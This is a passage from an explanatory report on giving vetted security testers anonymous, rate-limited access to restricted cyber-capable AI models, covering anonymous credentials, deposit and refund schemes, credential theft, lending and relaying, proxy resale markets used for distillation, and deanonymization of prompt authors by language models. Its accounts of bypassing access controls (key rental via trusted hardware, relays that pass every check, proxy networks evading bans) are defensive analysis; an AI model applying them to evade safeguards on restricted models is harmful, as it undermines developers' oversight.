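The secret key is the height at which the line crosses the vertical axis. Suppose that the server receives the point x = 3, y = 41. It learns nothing about k, because infinitely many lines pass through one point: k could be 20 with a slope of 7, or 11 with a slope of 10. Now suppose that the user tries to spend the same ticket on a different prompt, which gives the point x = 5, y = 55. The nullifier is a hash of the slope, so it is the same both times and the server notices the reuse. It can then solve for the key:

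> a = (55 − 41) / (5 − 3) = 7
>
> k = 41 − 7 × 3 = 20

Anyone who knows k can claim the deposit. An honest user never produces two points on one line, because each ticket has its own slope. Resending the same prompt after a lost connection is also safe, because it gives the same point.

Once the server has k, it can also identify all of the user's past requests, by hashing k with 0, 1, 2 and so on to compute the nullifier of every ticket the user ever spent. For a security firm, this exposure would be much worse than losing $100. A software fault could cause it by accident, for example if a user restored an old backup and the program reused a ticket number for a new prompt.

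Crapis and Buterin add a second stake for breaches of the usage policy, which the server can destroy but not keep.

### The encrypted balance that linked requests

In the first version, the user keeps every refund and must prove with each request that the server signed all of them. The proof for the last of the 496 requests has to cover 495 refunds. Crapis and Buterin's second version replaces the separate refunds with one encrypted total, E(R). The server can add a new refund without decrypting the total, and then signs the result.

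A reader who had worked as a machine-learning engineer at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, found that this made requests linkable. According to the proposal, the total would stay hidden inside the zero-knowledge proof, but its list of what the user submits included E(R) outside the proof. The server would therefore issue an encrypted total after one request and receive the same value with the next, so it could link the two without being able to read the balance. In a simulation, the reader recovered each user's complete chain of requests from the server's log.

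The repair is to disguise the total before each use. With a Pedersen commitment, one of the methods that Crapis and Buterin suggest, it has this form:

> E(R) = R·G + b·H

G and H are public curve points and b is a random number. Adding another random multiple of H changes the whole value but not R. The user then proves in zero knowledge that the disguised total matches one the server has signed. Crapis added this step to the specification and withdrew the second version's support for sending several requests at once, which needs more work.

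The same reader pointed out that refunds in either version let a dishonest server overstate the cost of a request, which an anonymous user can't dispute without giving up their anonymity. The reader suggested selling answers in a few fixed sizes at flat prices, with no refunds, and estimated that users would then pay 20–40% more for capacity they didn't use. Another reader asked what would stop users from exposing their own keys to recover D before the server had collected its payment, and suggested locking such funds for a time. The rate limits and the penalty for reuse, which distinguish this proposal from ordinary prepaid tokens, are its least tested parts. A developer who built a demonstration of most of the proposal left them out because they would have made it more complex and slowed down the proofs.

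### Paid for, but by whom?

A valid token shows that someone paid for a request or received it as part of a quota, and has not yet used it, but it doesn't show that the person is a security tester. IETF's *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), an April draft on authenticating automated visitors to websites, states that its method does not support lists of approved or banned users, or auditing of what a visitor does.

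A quota also limits the amount of use, which is only loosely related to danger. A cap of 500 requests a week would stop someone from running a cyber model around the clock, but it might leave enough requests for one serious attack. Credits can reflect risk a little better than a request count. Cloudflare suggests that a service using ACT could deduct more credits for suspicious requests, so a user who kept sending them would run out sooner.

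### Tying the quota to the access policy

The developer could give out tokens for the cyber model only in exchange for a proof that the user meets the access policy. ARC and ACT suit a developer that issues its own tokens, because checking them takes the issuer's secret key. A professional body couldn't issue them for OpenAI unless the two shared that key. The tester's credential can still come from the professional body, however, and the whole arrangement might run as follows:

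1. The tester's firm buys ordinary API credits by card, under its own name, and receives them as blind-signed tokens. Customers of every kind buy these, so the purchase doesn't mark the firm as a user of the cyber model.
2. Some days later, through an intermediary that hides the IP address, the tester's wallet proves the access policy and hands over some of the tokens as payment.
3. The wallet also sends a nullifier computed from the secret key in the tester's credential and the number of the week. If the tester comes back for a second allowance that week, the nullifier will be the same and the developer can refuse.
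4. The developer issues an anonymous credit token worth 5,000 credits, with the label "cyber model, week 49".
5. The tester spends from it all week without proving the policy again.

The developer would know which firms had bought credits, how many eligible people had drawn an allowance that week, and what each prompt contained. It could not tell from the tokens which firm or person had sent a prompt, or which prompts came from the same person. Schlesinger and Katz stress that everyone in the group must have the same label. The label stays visible each time the token is replaced, so a label unique to one tester would link all of that tester's requests.

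The limit in step 3 applies to each credential, so a tester with credentials from two professional bodies could get two allowances, unless both bodies built the same secret key into that tester's credentials.

Because of step 5, the facts can also be up to a week old. A tester who loses their job on Tuesday keeps access to the model until Sunday. The developer could shorten the period to a day, which would make the crowd smaller, or demand the policy proof with every request. Crapis and Buterin's design could support the second option if the key k behind the deposit were also the key in the tester's credential, so that one proof covered both. The tester's software would then again have to make a slow proof for every request.

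Checking the policy only once a week leaves a larger gap, because the credit token isn't tied to the person who qualified for it. Schlesinger and Katz describe how to give one away safely. The holder spends zero credits, which cancels the old nullifier, and the recipient gets a new token that holds the full balance and can't be traced to the original.

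## What stops an approved user from sharing access?

An approved tester could draw a week's credits for the cyber model and sell them, hand over the credential itself, or keep it and submit other people's prompts for a fee. Developers and issuers can prevent some kinds of sharing and limit the damage from the rest, but they can't stop an approved person from asking a question on someone else's behalf.

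### Theft, copying, lending and relaying

An outsider can get access through an approved user in four ways:

- A thief takes the credential, or takes control of the device that holds it, without the holder's consent.
- Someone copies the credential, so that several people can use it at once.
- The holder lends it, for example by handing over a laptop for an afternoon.
- The holder relays requests, which means keeping the credential, submitting an outsider's prompts and sending back the answers.

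Real leaks don't always fit one category. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would let a limited number of companies test its Mythos model, which it considered too dangerous for general release. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum got into the model that same day. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used the credentials of a forum member who worked for one of Anthropic's contractors. This was lending if that member agreed and theft otherwise. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the contractor.

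The table shows how well five defences work against each kind of leak.

| Defence | Theft | Copying | Lending | Relaying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on use | Limits the loss | Limits the loss, because all copies share one quota | Limits the loss | Limits the loss |
| Key in secure hardware | Stops a thief who doesn't have the device or control of it | Stops it unless someone breaks the chip | No effect | No effect |
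| Biometric check at each use | Stops most thieves | Helps only if the sensor and chip are sound | Stops it if the holder is absent | No effect |
| Lending means giving up something valuable | No effect, and the victim loses more | Deters the holder | Deters the holder, unless they can rent out a single use | No effect |
| Legal liability | Deters some thieves | Deters holders who expect to be caught | Same | Same |

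### Why copies are hard to notice

Nobody can link anonymous proofs to one another, so the developer can't tell when a user's login comes from an unlikely city. The credential's owner also loses login alerts. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes a security setting that alerts users to each login and lets them review which devices are signed in, but this works only because every session belongs to a known account.

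Stolen access can be hard to detect even when every request belongs to an account. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some of the misuse the company saw in mid-2026 involved business customers' stolen or misappropriated credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, a stolen key's requests look ordinary one at a time. If requests are unlinkable, the developer can only look at them that way.

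A credential is non-transferable if it works only for the person who received it. *LinkDID* (2023), a design for decentralised identity, describes anonymity and non-transferability as "fundamentally in conflict", because a verifier that doesn't check who is presenting a credential will struggle to notice that it has been passed to someone else. Its holders prove in zero knowledge that they know the private key of a registered identifier and that the credential belongs to that identifier. This stops someone who has obtained only the credential, but an approved user can still share access by giving away the key as well.

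A cap on use can also alert an honest owner that a credential has been stolen. Suppose a thief copies a credential that allows 200 requests a day, each with its own nullifier. The thief's software and the owner's will sooner or later produce the same nullifier, and the developer will reject whichever request comes second. If the owner's new request is rejected as a repeat, the owner has good reason to suspect a copy and can tell the issuer. But an owner who sold the copy won't report it, and can divide the quota with the buyer in advance so that they never use the same nullifier.

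### Keys that can't leave the device

If the issuer ties a credential to a key that never leaves a secure chip, a thief who copies every file on the tester's laptop still can't produce a valid proof, because each proof needs a fresh signature from the chip.

OpenAI already uses this idea to protect named accounts. It originally told individual users of its most permissive cyber models to stop using passwords by 1 June 2026 and sign in with passkeys (cryptographic keys that replace passwords) or physical security keys. It later required a physical key. Biometric Update gave the start date as 1 September, and OpenAI gave existing users until 1 October. The passkey must be stored on the physical key and be impossible to export, so one on a phone or in a password manager doesn't count. When a user registers a physical key, OpenAI checks a signed statement from the device identifying its model,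 and it rejects two specific key models.

A developer can choose the hardware for access to a cyber model more easily than a government can for a national ID. A government wallet has to run on the phones citizens own, some of which have weak chips. A developer with a few thousand approved testers can ask them to buy one of a few well-tested hardware keys.

Checking the hardware could compromise anonymity if the developer saw the same device key each time. *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs* (2023) suggests having one issuer check that certified hardware generated the key and sign a credential stating the result. Other issuers can then tie their own credentials to the same hardware without the holder revealing the device's public key again.

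Hardware offers less protection once the tester has signed in. A thief who controls the tester's computer may be able to use an open session, which is one reason OpenAI shortened sessions for accounts with the stricter setting. Instead of following the hardware rule, organisations can attest that their own sign-in system resists phishing. Their software then reaches the API with a project key, a string of characters that an employee could copy. For GPT-6 Cyber, the IP allowlist makes a copied key less useful.

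*Privacy-Preserving Authentication*, a survey of these methods, mentions another defence against theft, in which the holder spreads a credential over several devices and needs a minimum number of them to use it, so a thief with only the laptop would fail. The survey also stresses that binding a credential to hardware doesn't stop people from lending the hardware to, for example, a family member or friend. Still, the owner of a physical key has to manage without it while it is lent out, which makes it hard to lend to a hundred people.

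### Checking the person as well as the device

A biometric check could show that the approved person is present. One proposal is a hardware token that displays a photo of the holder, but this only helps when a guard can check the photo in person, not when the user connects to a remote server. Another is to include a biometric template, such as a numerical description of a fingerprint, as an attribute in the credential. The holder's device could compare a new scan with the template and prove that they match without sending either to the developer.

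The developer would then have to trust the sensor. *Personhood credentials* (2024), a paper on ways to prove that an internet user is a real person, warns that it is hard to verify that specialised biometric hardware has no backdoor. General-purpose hardware may not be sensitive enough to catch presentation attacks, in which someone shows the sensor a fake, such as a photograph or a moulded finger. Many civil liberties groups also object to biometric systems, particularly those without strong checks against abuse. It would be hard to persuade testers to give a fingerprint to join a scheme meant to spare them from giving a developer their passports.

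The check is also impractical for much of the work. A tester's software may send thousands of requests overnight, and the tester won't scan a finger for each one. The tester could scan once at the start of a session, but anyone could then use the session until it ended. The check does little to stop a holder who wants to share access, since the holder can do the scan for the other person.

### Making it expensive to lend

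Another approach is to make sharing a credential also mean sharing something the holder would rather keep. *Authentication Without Identification using Anonymous Credential System* (2009) names two versions. In "PKI-assured" non-transferability, sharing the credential also means sharing a valuable secret key from outside the system, such as one that can sign contracts in the holder's name. In the "all-or-nothing" version, all of a person's credentials depend on one secret, so a tester who shares access to the cyber model also shares their digital driving licence and diploma.

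Crapis and Buterin's deposit scheme has a similar effect, because anyone who learns the key behind a deposit can claim the money. A $100 deposit would discourage a tester from selling the key to a stranger for $20, but not for $500.

This approach has at least three weaknesses. First, existing systems don't implement it well. Many large deployments of anonymous credentials put a "link secret" into each credential in disguised form. But according to *Bringing data minimization to digital wallets at scale with general-purpose zero-knowledge proofs*, Hyperledger AnonCreds, one of the main ones, doesn't properly achieve all-or-nothing non-transferability.

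A secret shared across credentials can also harm honest holders. *A Decentralised Digital Identity Architecture* (2019) rejects master keys because someone could force a holder to prove that two credentials use the same key. For example, an official might make a tester show that an anonymous research credential and a passport belong to the same person. The paper favors outside safeguards, such as escrow services or hardware that is hard to counterfeit.

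Finally, trusted hardware lets people rent out a key without handing it over. *Liquefaction* (2024) calls this "key encumbrance". The owner puts the key in a trusted execution environment, an area of a processor that even the machine's operator isn't meant to be able to read, and a program there controls who may use the key and for what. The paper's example is a briber who rents someone's key to cast a vote. A tester could rent out access to the cyber model while keeping for themselves the power to sign contracts with the same key. In *TEEvil* (2019), Puddu, Lain and colleagues built a prototype rental service for online accounts and concluded that none of the countermeasures they considered was easy to put into practice.

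*Liquefaction* mentions one proposed countermeasure, a proof of "complete knowledge", which shows that a single person knows the key directly and can use it without restriction. This seems to conflict with the hardware defence, because a key locked in a secure chip is safe from copying only if its owner never learns it.

### Why a relay passes every check

If a stranger messages an approved tester a question for the cyber model and the tester types it in, every check correctly passes, because the approved person is using the approved device. The tester's chip signs the proof, the tester's finger is on the sensor, and the tester doesn't give anyone a valuable key.

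NIST, the US standards agency, defines authentication as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a security key. This proof covers the device and the account, but it doesn't show who wrote the prompt. A stronger cryptographic proof would have the same limit.

Requiring testers to write their own prompts wouldn't stop them from sharing access. Honest testers routinely paste in error messages, clients' emails and colleagues' questions, and their software writes many of their prompts. A colleague's question can be worded exactly like one from a stranger who is paying the tester for access.

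OpenAI therefore deals with relays by contract. Users approved for its cyber programme may not resell or proxy their access, build it into products for customers, or let outside users reach it. This gives OpenAI grounds to remove a relay once it finds one.

### The market in relayed access

Relaying is already a large business. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three campaigns by the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax to train models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. Together the companies exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so they used commercial proxy services that resell it. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation requests with unrelated customers' requests to make them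 harder to detect. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Later reports describe the same trade. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory warning about "transfer stations", proxies that hide where requests come from. The US agencies also said that Chinese AI companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them across teams of developers. In the same month, Markovic (2026) reported in *80,000 relay servers help users in China* on research into relay servers that help users in China hide their identity. The article gives two counts of these servers, the lower of which is more than 10,800.

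Many people who buy resold access have ordinary reasons for doing so. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without disclosing how they obtain it. In papers from two major AI conferences, they found 92 projects that used language models through an API, 21 of which used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 such services in 187 papers, mostly by researchers in places such as China where the official services are restricted.

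These customers often don't get what they pay for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model endpoints from three of the services, and 11 failed a test designed to recognise a model from its answers. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% on a set of medical questions through the official API and about 37% through the shadow APIs. The risk of being cheated may put off some buyers, but the market still exists.

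The reports show that an approved tester who wanted to sell access would have no trouble finding buyers, but they don't show how many vetted testers would share their access. The accounts in Anthropic's report were fraudulent from the start, and a tester with a career to protect has more to lose than someone who opens accounts for a living.

### How much could outsiders gain?

If a cap applies to each person, the developer can calculate the most that outsiders could gain from lending and relaying:

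> outsiders' requests per day = holders × share who lend × daily cap

If 1% of 10,000 holders lend their credentials, and each credential is capped at 200 requests a day, outsiders gain at most 20,000 requests a day. The 1% is an assumption, and the calculation also assumes that nobody holds two credentials and that lenders give away their whole quota. Stolen credentials would add to the total.

A cap is most effective against bulk copying of a model's abilities, because that takes many answers. The next table uses the same 100 lenders and compares the smallest campaign in Anthropic's report, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, with the total for all three campaigns.

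| Daily cap per holder | Outsiders' requests per day | Time to reach 150,000 | Time to reach 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 20,000 | 7.5 days | 800 days |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.5 days | 160 days |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 3.6 hours | 16 days |

Under a cap of 200 requests a day, outsiders would need more than two years to match the three campaigns, and the model would be obsolete by then. But a tester whose software sends 10,000 requests a day couldn't work under that cap. Raising it to 10,000 would let outsiders match the campaigns in about two weeks.

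The number of credentials matters as much as the cap. The 24,000 fraudulent accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, so a limit of 200 a day would have delayed each account by a few days at most. Checking people properly and issuing one credential per person would have been a much bigger obstacle, because the companies would have needed thousands of approved people willing to help. In this respect, a carefully issued anonymous credential could protect better than a named account that anyone can open with an email address.

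Developers also have defences that don't depend on counting. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. In February, the company had said it was working on tools to detect coordinated accounts and on ways to make Claude's answers less useful for training other models. Changing the answers could also work on anonymous requests, but detecting coordinated accounts requires linking requests to accounts.

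A cap does little when a single answer could be dangerous. Someone who wants help with one step in making a pathogen may need only a few requests, and any cap that lets a biologist work will allow those. What matters then is whether even one approved person will pass on the question. Suppose that each holder has a 1% chance of doing so, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n holders does is:

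> 1 − 0.99ⁿ

For 40 holders this is about 33%, and for 500 it is over 99%. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, made the same point about Mythos. Anthropic had limited the model to about 40 companies, but Lindner thought thousands of people within them probably had access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that "the more they add to this elite group", the likelier a leak became. For capabilities of this kind, keeping the group small and refusing the most dangerous requests from everyone will reduce the risk more than a quota.

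### Someone to question

Knowing every user's name helps a developer respond after something has gone wrong, but it doesn't help the developer recognise a relayed prompt when it arrives. The developer can suspend the account, ask the tester to explain the request and contact the tester's employer. If the tester says that a thief sent the request, a hardware key makes that claim easier to check, because the thief would have needed the key or control of the tester's computer.

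Anthropic exposed the distillation campaigns through links between requests rather than account names, since the accounts were fraudulent. DeepSeek's accounts had shared payment methods and coordinated timing, and request metadata let Anthropic trace them to particular researchers. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. A well-designed anonymous system would remove the payment records and IP addresses, leaving mainly the timing and content of the prompts as ways to link requests.

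*Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) argues that the US government already has the legal tools to pursue the resellers who supply China. But resellers may be hard to find. Of the 17 services that Zhang and colleagues identified, 15 were run by individuals who did not clearly identify themselves, and only one had a valid company registration.

Approved holders are easier to deter because somebody has checked who they are. Even an anonymous tester takes a risk by selling access, since the buyer or the relay service may know the seller's name and could give it to the police. But the developer is much less likely to find an anonymous seller on its own. An investigator can buy access from a relay, send a prompt containing an unusual phrase, and search the developer's logs for it. With named accounts, the search identifies the account the relay is using,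 but with unlinkable credentials it finds only a valid proof that could have come from any of the 10,000 holders.

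## Do the prompts give the user away anyway?

Even if the credential and the payment tokens work perfectly, so that neither reveals the tester's name or links one request to another, the developer still receives everything the tester sends to the model. A prompt may fit only one of the 10,000 holders who could have produced the valid proof sent with it, and language models have become good at working out who wrote a text.

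### One session with the cyber model

Suppose a hospital has hired the tester's firm to look for weaknesses in its network. The tester connects a coding tool to the cyber model and works through the afternoon. The table lists what the developer receives in this invented session.

| What reaches the developer | What it can give away | Can the tester hold it back? |
|---|---|---|
| Network address | The firm's office or the tester's home | Yes, by going through an intermediary |
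| Times of the requests | Time zone and working habits, which help to link sessions | Partly, by delaying some requests |
| The folder name "jmurphy/hospital-test", which the tool attaches | The tester's name and the kind of client | Yes, if the tester notices it |
| Scan results with the hospital's host names (the names of its machines) | The client | Yes, by using placeholders |
| A script the firm wrote, with its comments | The firm, especially if part of the script is public | Partly |
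| Questions in the tester's own words | A writing style that may match older chats or public posts | Partly, by rewriting them |
| Earlier messages from the session | Everything above, attached to each new request | Only by starting a new session |

Only the folder name contains the tester's name. Most of the other items point to the client or the firm, so the developer would need another source, such as the hospital's published contracts or the firm's staff page, to identify the tester. This would be easy if the firm had only one tester.

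A coding tool can also supply details that the user never typed. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) describes an early run in which Anthropic's tool Claude Code was working out who wrote a text and quoted the email address of the account holder, who had written it. An anonymous user might have no account email to leak, but a tool could still pick up a name from the computer's settings.

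The session history weakens the user's anonymity the most. Chat software normally resends the earlier conversation with each new message, because the model has no memory between requests. If the tester's first message contains a host name, every later request in that session contains it too. Using a separate unlinkable token for each request then achieves very little, because the developer can match the requests by their shared text.

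The tester could replace the host names with placeholders and have software on their own computer put the real names back into the answers. This would make the model slightly less useful, since names can be informative. A server called "backup-old", for example, is a good place to look for unpatched software.

### Recognising an author from the text

A prompt with no names in it may still resemble other things its author has written. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *De-Anonymization at Scale via Tournament-Style Attribution*, tested this on anonymous reviews of papers submitted to an AI conference. Given one review, their system looks for others by the same person:

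1. It turns every review into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and keeps the 2,000 reviews closest to the target.
2. A language model compares the target with ten candidates at a time and picks the two likeliest. The winners go into new groups until no more than 20 remain.
3. The system repeats this tournament five times with different random groups and ranks the candidates by their total points.

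The pool held between 27,095 and 75,501 reviews, depending on the year. Nine volunteers supplied 25 test cases and checked the results for their own work. The top five candidates included a correct match in 28% of cases and the top 20 in 44%, whereas 20 random picks would succeed about 0.13% of the time. With only 25 cases, the true rate for the top 20 could easily be anywhere from about 27% to 63%. The system produces a shortlist even when the author wrote nothing else in the pool, so the test doesn't show how often it would identify the wrong person.

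Zhang and Zhang's system links texts without naming anyone. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) used AI agents with web search to identify people by name. They tested the agents on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. The researchers summarised each user's posts and removed names, handles and links. The agents named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. Lermen and colleagues warn that these people were easier to find than most, since they had never tried to hide.

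Another of their tests used transcripts of an AI system's interviews with scientists about their work, which resemble prompts more closely. Of 33 scientists who discussed their past research, the agents appeared to name nine correctly and two wrongly. There was no answer key, so Lermen and colleagues had to judge the matches themselves.

In the newest work, from December 2026, Desai and colleagues gave models a single text and asked who had written it. The models had no web access and no list of candidates. The texts included 15,136 conference reviews from 2020 by 3,342 reviewers. Neither the reviews nor the record of who wrote them had ever been public. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. It also identified the username behind 31% of 1,258 recent Reddit comments.

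Individual results varied widely around those averages. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 69% of comments by users with more than 500 posts in the same forum over the past year, but only 2% by users with none. It did especially well in a C++ programming forum, where it correctly attributed 79% of comments. A tester who often discusses code in public is therefore much easier to identify than one who never posts. In the tests on recent public writing, Fable 5.2 was right 87% of the time when it reported at least 25% confidence, so someone using it could discard the less confident guesses.

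### How far do these results apply to prompts?

People write prompts to get something done, and they often write very little. In the data that Pham and colleagues used for the matching experiment described earlier, users wrote a median of 45 words per conversation with a general chatbot and 58 with a coding agent, compared with a median of 335 in a standard collection of blog posts. Reddit posts are about as short as prompts, but the Reddit collection in the same comparison has about 300 per person, compared with seven conversations per chatbot user.

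In *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) trained software to identify chatbot users from very short prompts, with a median length of 98 characters. They took 20 prompts from each of 1,034 users and used most of these prompts for training. When a new prompt was certain to come from one of these users, the software's first guess was right 64% of the time. Word choice was a better clue than meaning. Some of this success may come from people reusing templates, because the study didn't filter out near-identical prompts.

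The software did much worse when the author might be a stranger. Patel and colleagues measured this with the equal error rate, which is the error rate when the system is adjusted to wrongly accept strangers as often as it wrongly rejects known users. Their two best methods had rates of 38% and 42%, while guessing would give 50%. A developer with anonymous users usually faces this harder problem, because it can't assume that a new prompt comes from someone whose earlier prompts it has on file.

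Pham and colleagues removed file paths, web addresses, usernames and project names from the prompts and still reported a match rate of 50–75% for coding-agent users, a figure that already allowed for strangers. But a person counted as identified after just one correct match, so the rate does not show that the attack identified most conversations.

False matches also matter. Suppose 500 people use a cyber model anonymously, and the developer has older, named conversations for 100 of them. If the attack correctly identifies 60% of those 100 and falsely matches 10% of the other 400, the developer gets 60 correct names and at least 40 wrong ones. It would have good reason to look more closely at everyone the attack matched, but not to ban them.

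Pham and colleagues also tried to group anonymous conversations by author without identifying anyone. They scored the groups from 0 to 1, with higher scores for both keeping different authors apart and keeping each author's conversations together. The coding-agent groups scored about 0.45–0.6 and the chatbot groups 0.4–0.5, while crude groupings, such as putting every conversation in one group, scored 0.1–0.3. Grouping conversations this way partly restores the links that unlinkable tokens are meant to remove.

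The tester may be easier to recognise than these averages suggest. Pham and colleagues modelled people who switch to anonymous access after using a named account, and many testers would do the same. A list of suspects can also help the developer. When Desai and colleagues gave Fable 5.2 the conference's public list of 3,672 reviewers, its success rate on a sample of 2,000 reviews rose from 55% to 76%. In the weak reading of anonymous access, the developer has a similar list because it approved every tester.

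However, software writes many of the tester's prompts. In tests by Desai and colleagues, models could name the human author of only 1–4% of public reviews that a detector had labelled as AI-generated. Prompts written by software may therefore reveal little about the tester's style, although they can still contain the hospital's host names.

### Rewriting the prompt

The tester could ask another model to reword each prompt. In Patel and colleagues' test, this cut correct first guesses from 64% to 43%. Desai and colleagues had Google's Gemini 4 Argon disguise the style of several kinds of text. Claude Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying the writer then fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a small set of private reviews. Famous or prolific authors were harder to hide. Of 34 stories by authors very familiar to the model, it correctly attributed 32 before the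 rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards.

Pham and colleagues tried several defences, including a scrubber that replaces names with placeholders and removes habits such as unusual capitals and catchphrases. They found almost no benefit when they counted the people identified instead of the texts matched. A user with 27 conversations needs the defence to work on all 27, because one correct match is enough to identify them.

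Style can also mislead the developer. Desai and colleagues asked Opus 5.5 to write comments in the style of Reddit users, giving it only their usernames and the name of the forum. They tested 166 users whom the model had rated as familiar and recognised from their real comments. For 74 of them, the model attributed at least one of its own imitations to the person it had imitated. A dishonest tester could therefore disguise a prompt as a colleague's, which is another reason not to treat a match as proof.

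### Token counts and timing

Requests also differ in ways that have nothing to do with wording. In the online discussion of Crapis and Buterin's payment scheme, the former Hugging Face engineer who found the linkable balance listed several measurements that a server can make:

- the number of tokens (the short pieces of text that a model processes) in each answer
- the delay before the first token, which depends on the length of the prompt and on whether the server has recently processed similar text
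- the speed of the rest of the answer
- on some servers, how often the main model accepts words drafted by a smaller one, which varies with the subject

The engineer argued that software could use these measurements to group many anonymous requests by user. The engineer compared this to attacks on Tor, a network that hides users' IP addresses, in which an observer matches the traffic going in with the traffic coming out. The argument is plausible, but the engineer did not report testing it on requests to language models. Traffic patterns also matter less to a developer that can read the prompts, since the text usually contains much better clues than its length does. They would become more important if hardware hid the text from the developer.

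The engineer cited a flaw in vLLM, an open-source program for running language models. When two prompts begin the same way, vLLM can reuse its work on the shared beginning, so the second answer starts sooner. Another customer on the same server could guess how someone's prompt began, send that guess, and time the reply. A quick reply would suggest the guess was right.

vLLM's security advisory (2025) confirms the figure quoted in the discussion. It measures the leak by AUC, which here is the probability that a random matching prompt gets a faster reply than a random non-matching one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 0.571 when the prompts shared one token and 0.99 when they shared eight. The test used one model on a single device, with the cache set to compare text two tokens at a time. vLLM rated the flaw low severity and fixed it in version 0.9.0.

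The flaw helps a rival customer more than the developer, who runs the cache and doesn't need to time anything. The rival could confirm that somebody had recently sent a prompt beginning with a certain hospital's host name, but not who had sent it. Giving each customer a separate cache would prevent this, but the server would have to know which requests came from the same customer. Giving each session a separate cache would prevent it without requiring the server to link a customer's sessions.

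The engineer's proposal for selling answers at flat prices would hide differences in size by padding each answer to one of a few fixed lengths, such as 256, 512, 1,024 or 2,048 tokens. Requests of the same class would then look much alike to the billing system and take roughly the same time, but the prompts themselves would still be readable.

### Open Anonymity and ProxyGPT

Two existing systems hide the sender but leave the text readable. The Open Anonymity Project's *oa-chat* is a chat app that runs in the user's browser. The user gets blind-signed tickets and exchanges one for a new temporary access key at the start of each session. The blind signature prevents the project from matching a key to the person who received the ticket. The company running the model sees the key and the prompts, but no account. Requests within a session share a key, but the company can't use the keys to link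 one session to another.

The user's computer keeps the only copy of the chat history. The project says users don't have to trust its operators, because none of its components holds a user's identity. It also says that the company running the model can read the prompts. Two doctoral students, Ken Liu and Erik Chi, founded the project. In Brave's podcast episode *Your AI Chats Aren’t Private (And How “Unlinkable Inference” Can Help)*, Liu explained that the design protects questions like where to get antidepressants in Palo Alto. Many people might ask that, so it is sensitive mainly if the company knows who is asking. But a therapy session that begins with the user's CV identifies the user even if the account doesn't.

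The project's description of the app gives no figure for delay and doesn't explain how the project deals with abuse. Any delay should come mostly at the start of a session, because the user needs a new key only once per session. The company running the model could refuse a dangerous request or cancel a session's key, but it could not recognise the same person by their next key. A developer could combine this design with tiered access by issuing keys for the cyber model only to people who prove they meet the access policy.

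*ProxyGPT* (Pham, Sheffey and colleagues, 2024) is a working system that hides ChatGPT and Claude users behind other people's accounts. The user sends a prompt through Tor to a volunteer, whose browser submits it from the volunteer's account and returns the answer. Volunteers earn electronic cash, based on Chaum's blind signatures, which they can spend on anonymous chats of their own. Occasional audits use cryptographic proofs to check that volunteers haven't altered the answers.

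The developer sees the volunteer's account, and neither the developer nor the volunteer learns the user's name or IP address. But the volunteer's browser has to handle the prompt in readable form, so the tester would show the hospital's host names to a stranger as well as to the developer. The relay adds less than ten seconds to a response on average, which is tolerable for a long research task but would make software that sends thousands of short requests very slow.

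Volunteers can limit abuse by running a small safety model in their browsers that rejects prompts they don't want to submit. This filter might block much of a penetration tester's legitimate work, for the same reason ordinary models refuse it. The developer can also pose as a user, send a prompt it will recognise and restrict the volunteer's account that submits it. An approved tester who volunteered access to a cyber model would break OpenAI's rule against proxying.

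Neither system removes clues from the text, although ProxyGPT can warn users about some personal details. Cryptography could in principle let a model answer a prompt that the model's developer can't read, but Pham, Sheffey and colleagues cite a method that took eight minutes to produce one token with a small model.

### Is it pointless to hide only the name?

One participant in the discussion of Crapis and Buterin's scheme saw "little point in hiding identity if the prompts are not protected". The participant argued that people who really wanted privacy would run a model on their own hardware. According to a later comment, anyone who used such a service for long enough would give themselves away through their prompts.

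Another participant replied that payment and content are separate layers that each need their own protection, just as people still use encrypted web connections even though websites can recognise a browser by its settings. Someone else said that breaking up profiles is valuable. If a person asks about a local restaurant and later asks how to overthrow the Iranian government, an AI company that can't link the two questions doesn't learn where the person asking about the government likes to eat.

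The tester cannot run GPT-6 Cyber privately, because it runs on OpenAI's servers. One participant estimated that the hardware to run a leading model privately, even for ordinary use, would cost around $50,000.

The sceptics are right that identifying people from text no longer takes much effort. Lermen and colleagues paid $1–4 per profile, and at that price a developer could try to identify 10,000 anonymous testers for $10,000–40,000. A developer's promise not to do this may protect testers more than the expense does.

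Even so, unlinkable credentials make it harder to identify users from the developer's logs, which with ordinary accounts show who sent every request. An employee who browses the logs, or a thief who steals them, would have to run a separate analysis to put names to most of the prompts, and some of the names would be wrong.

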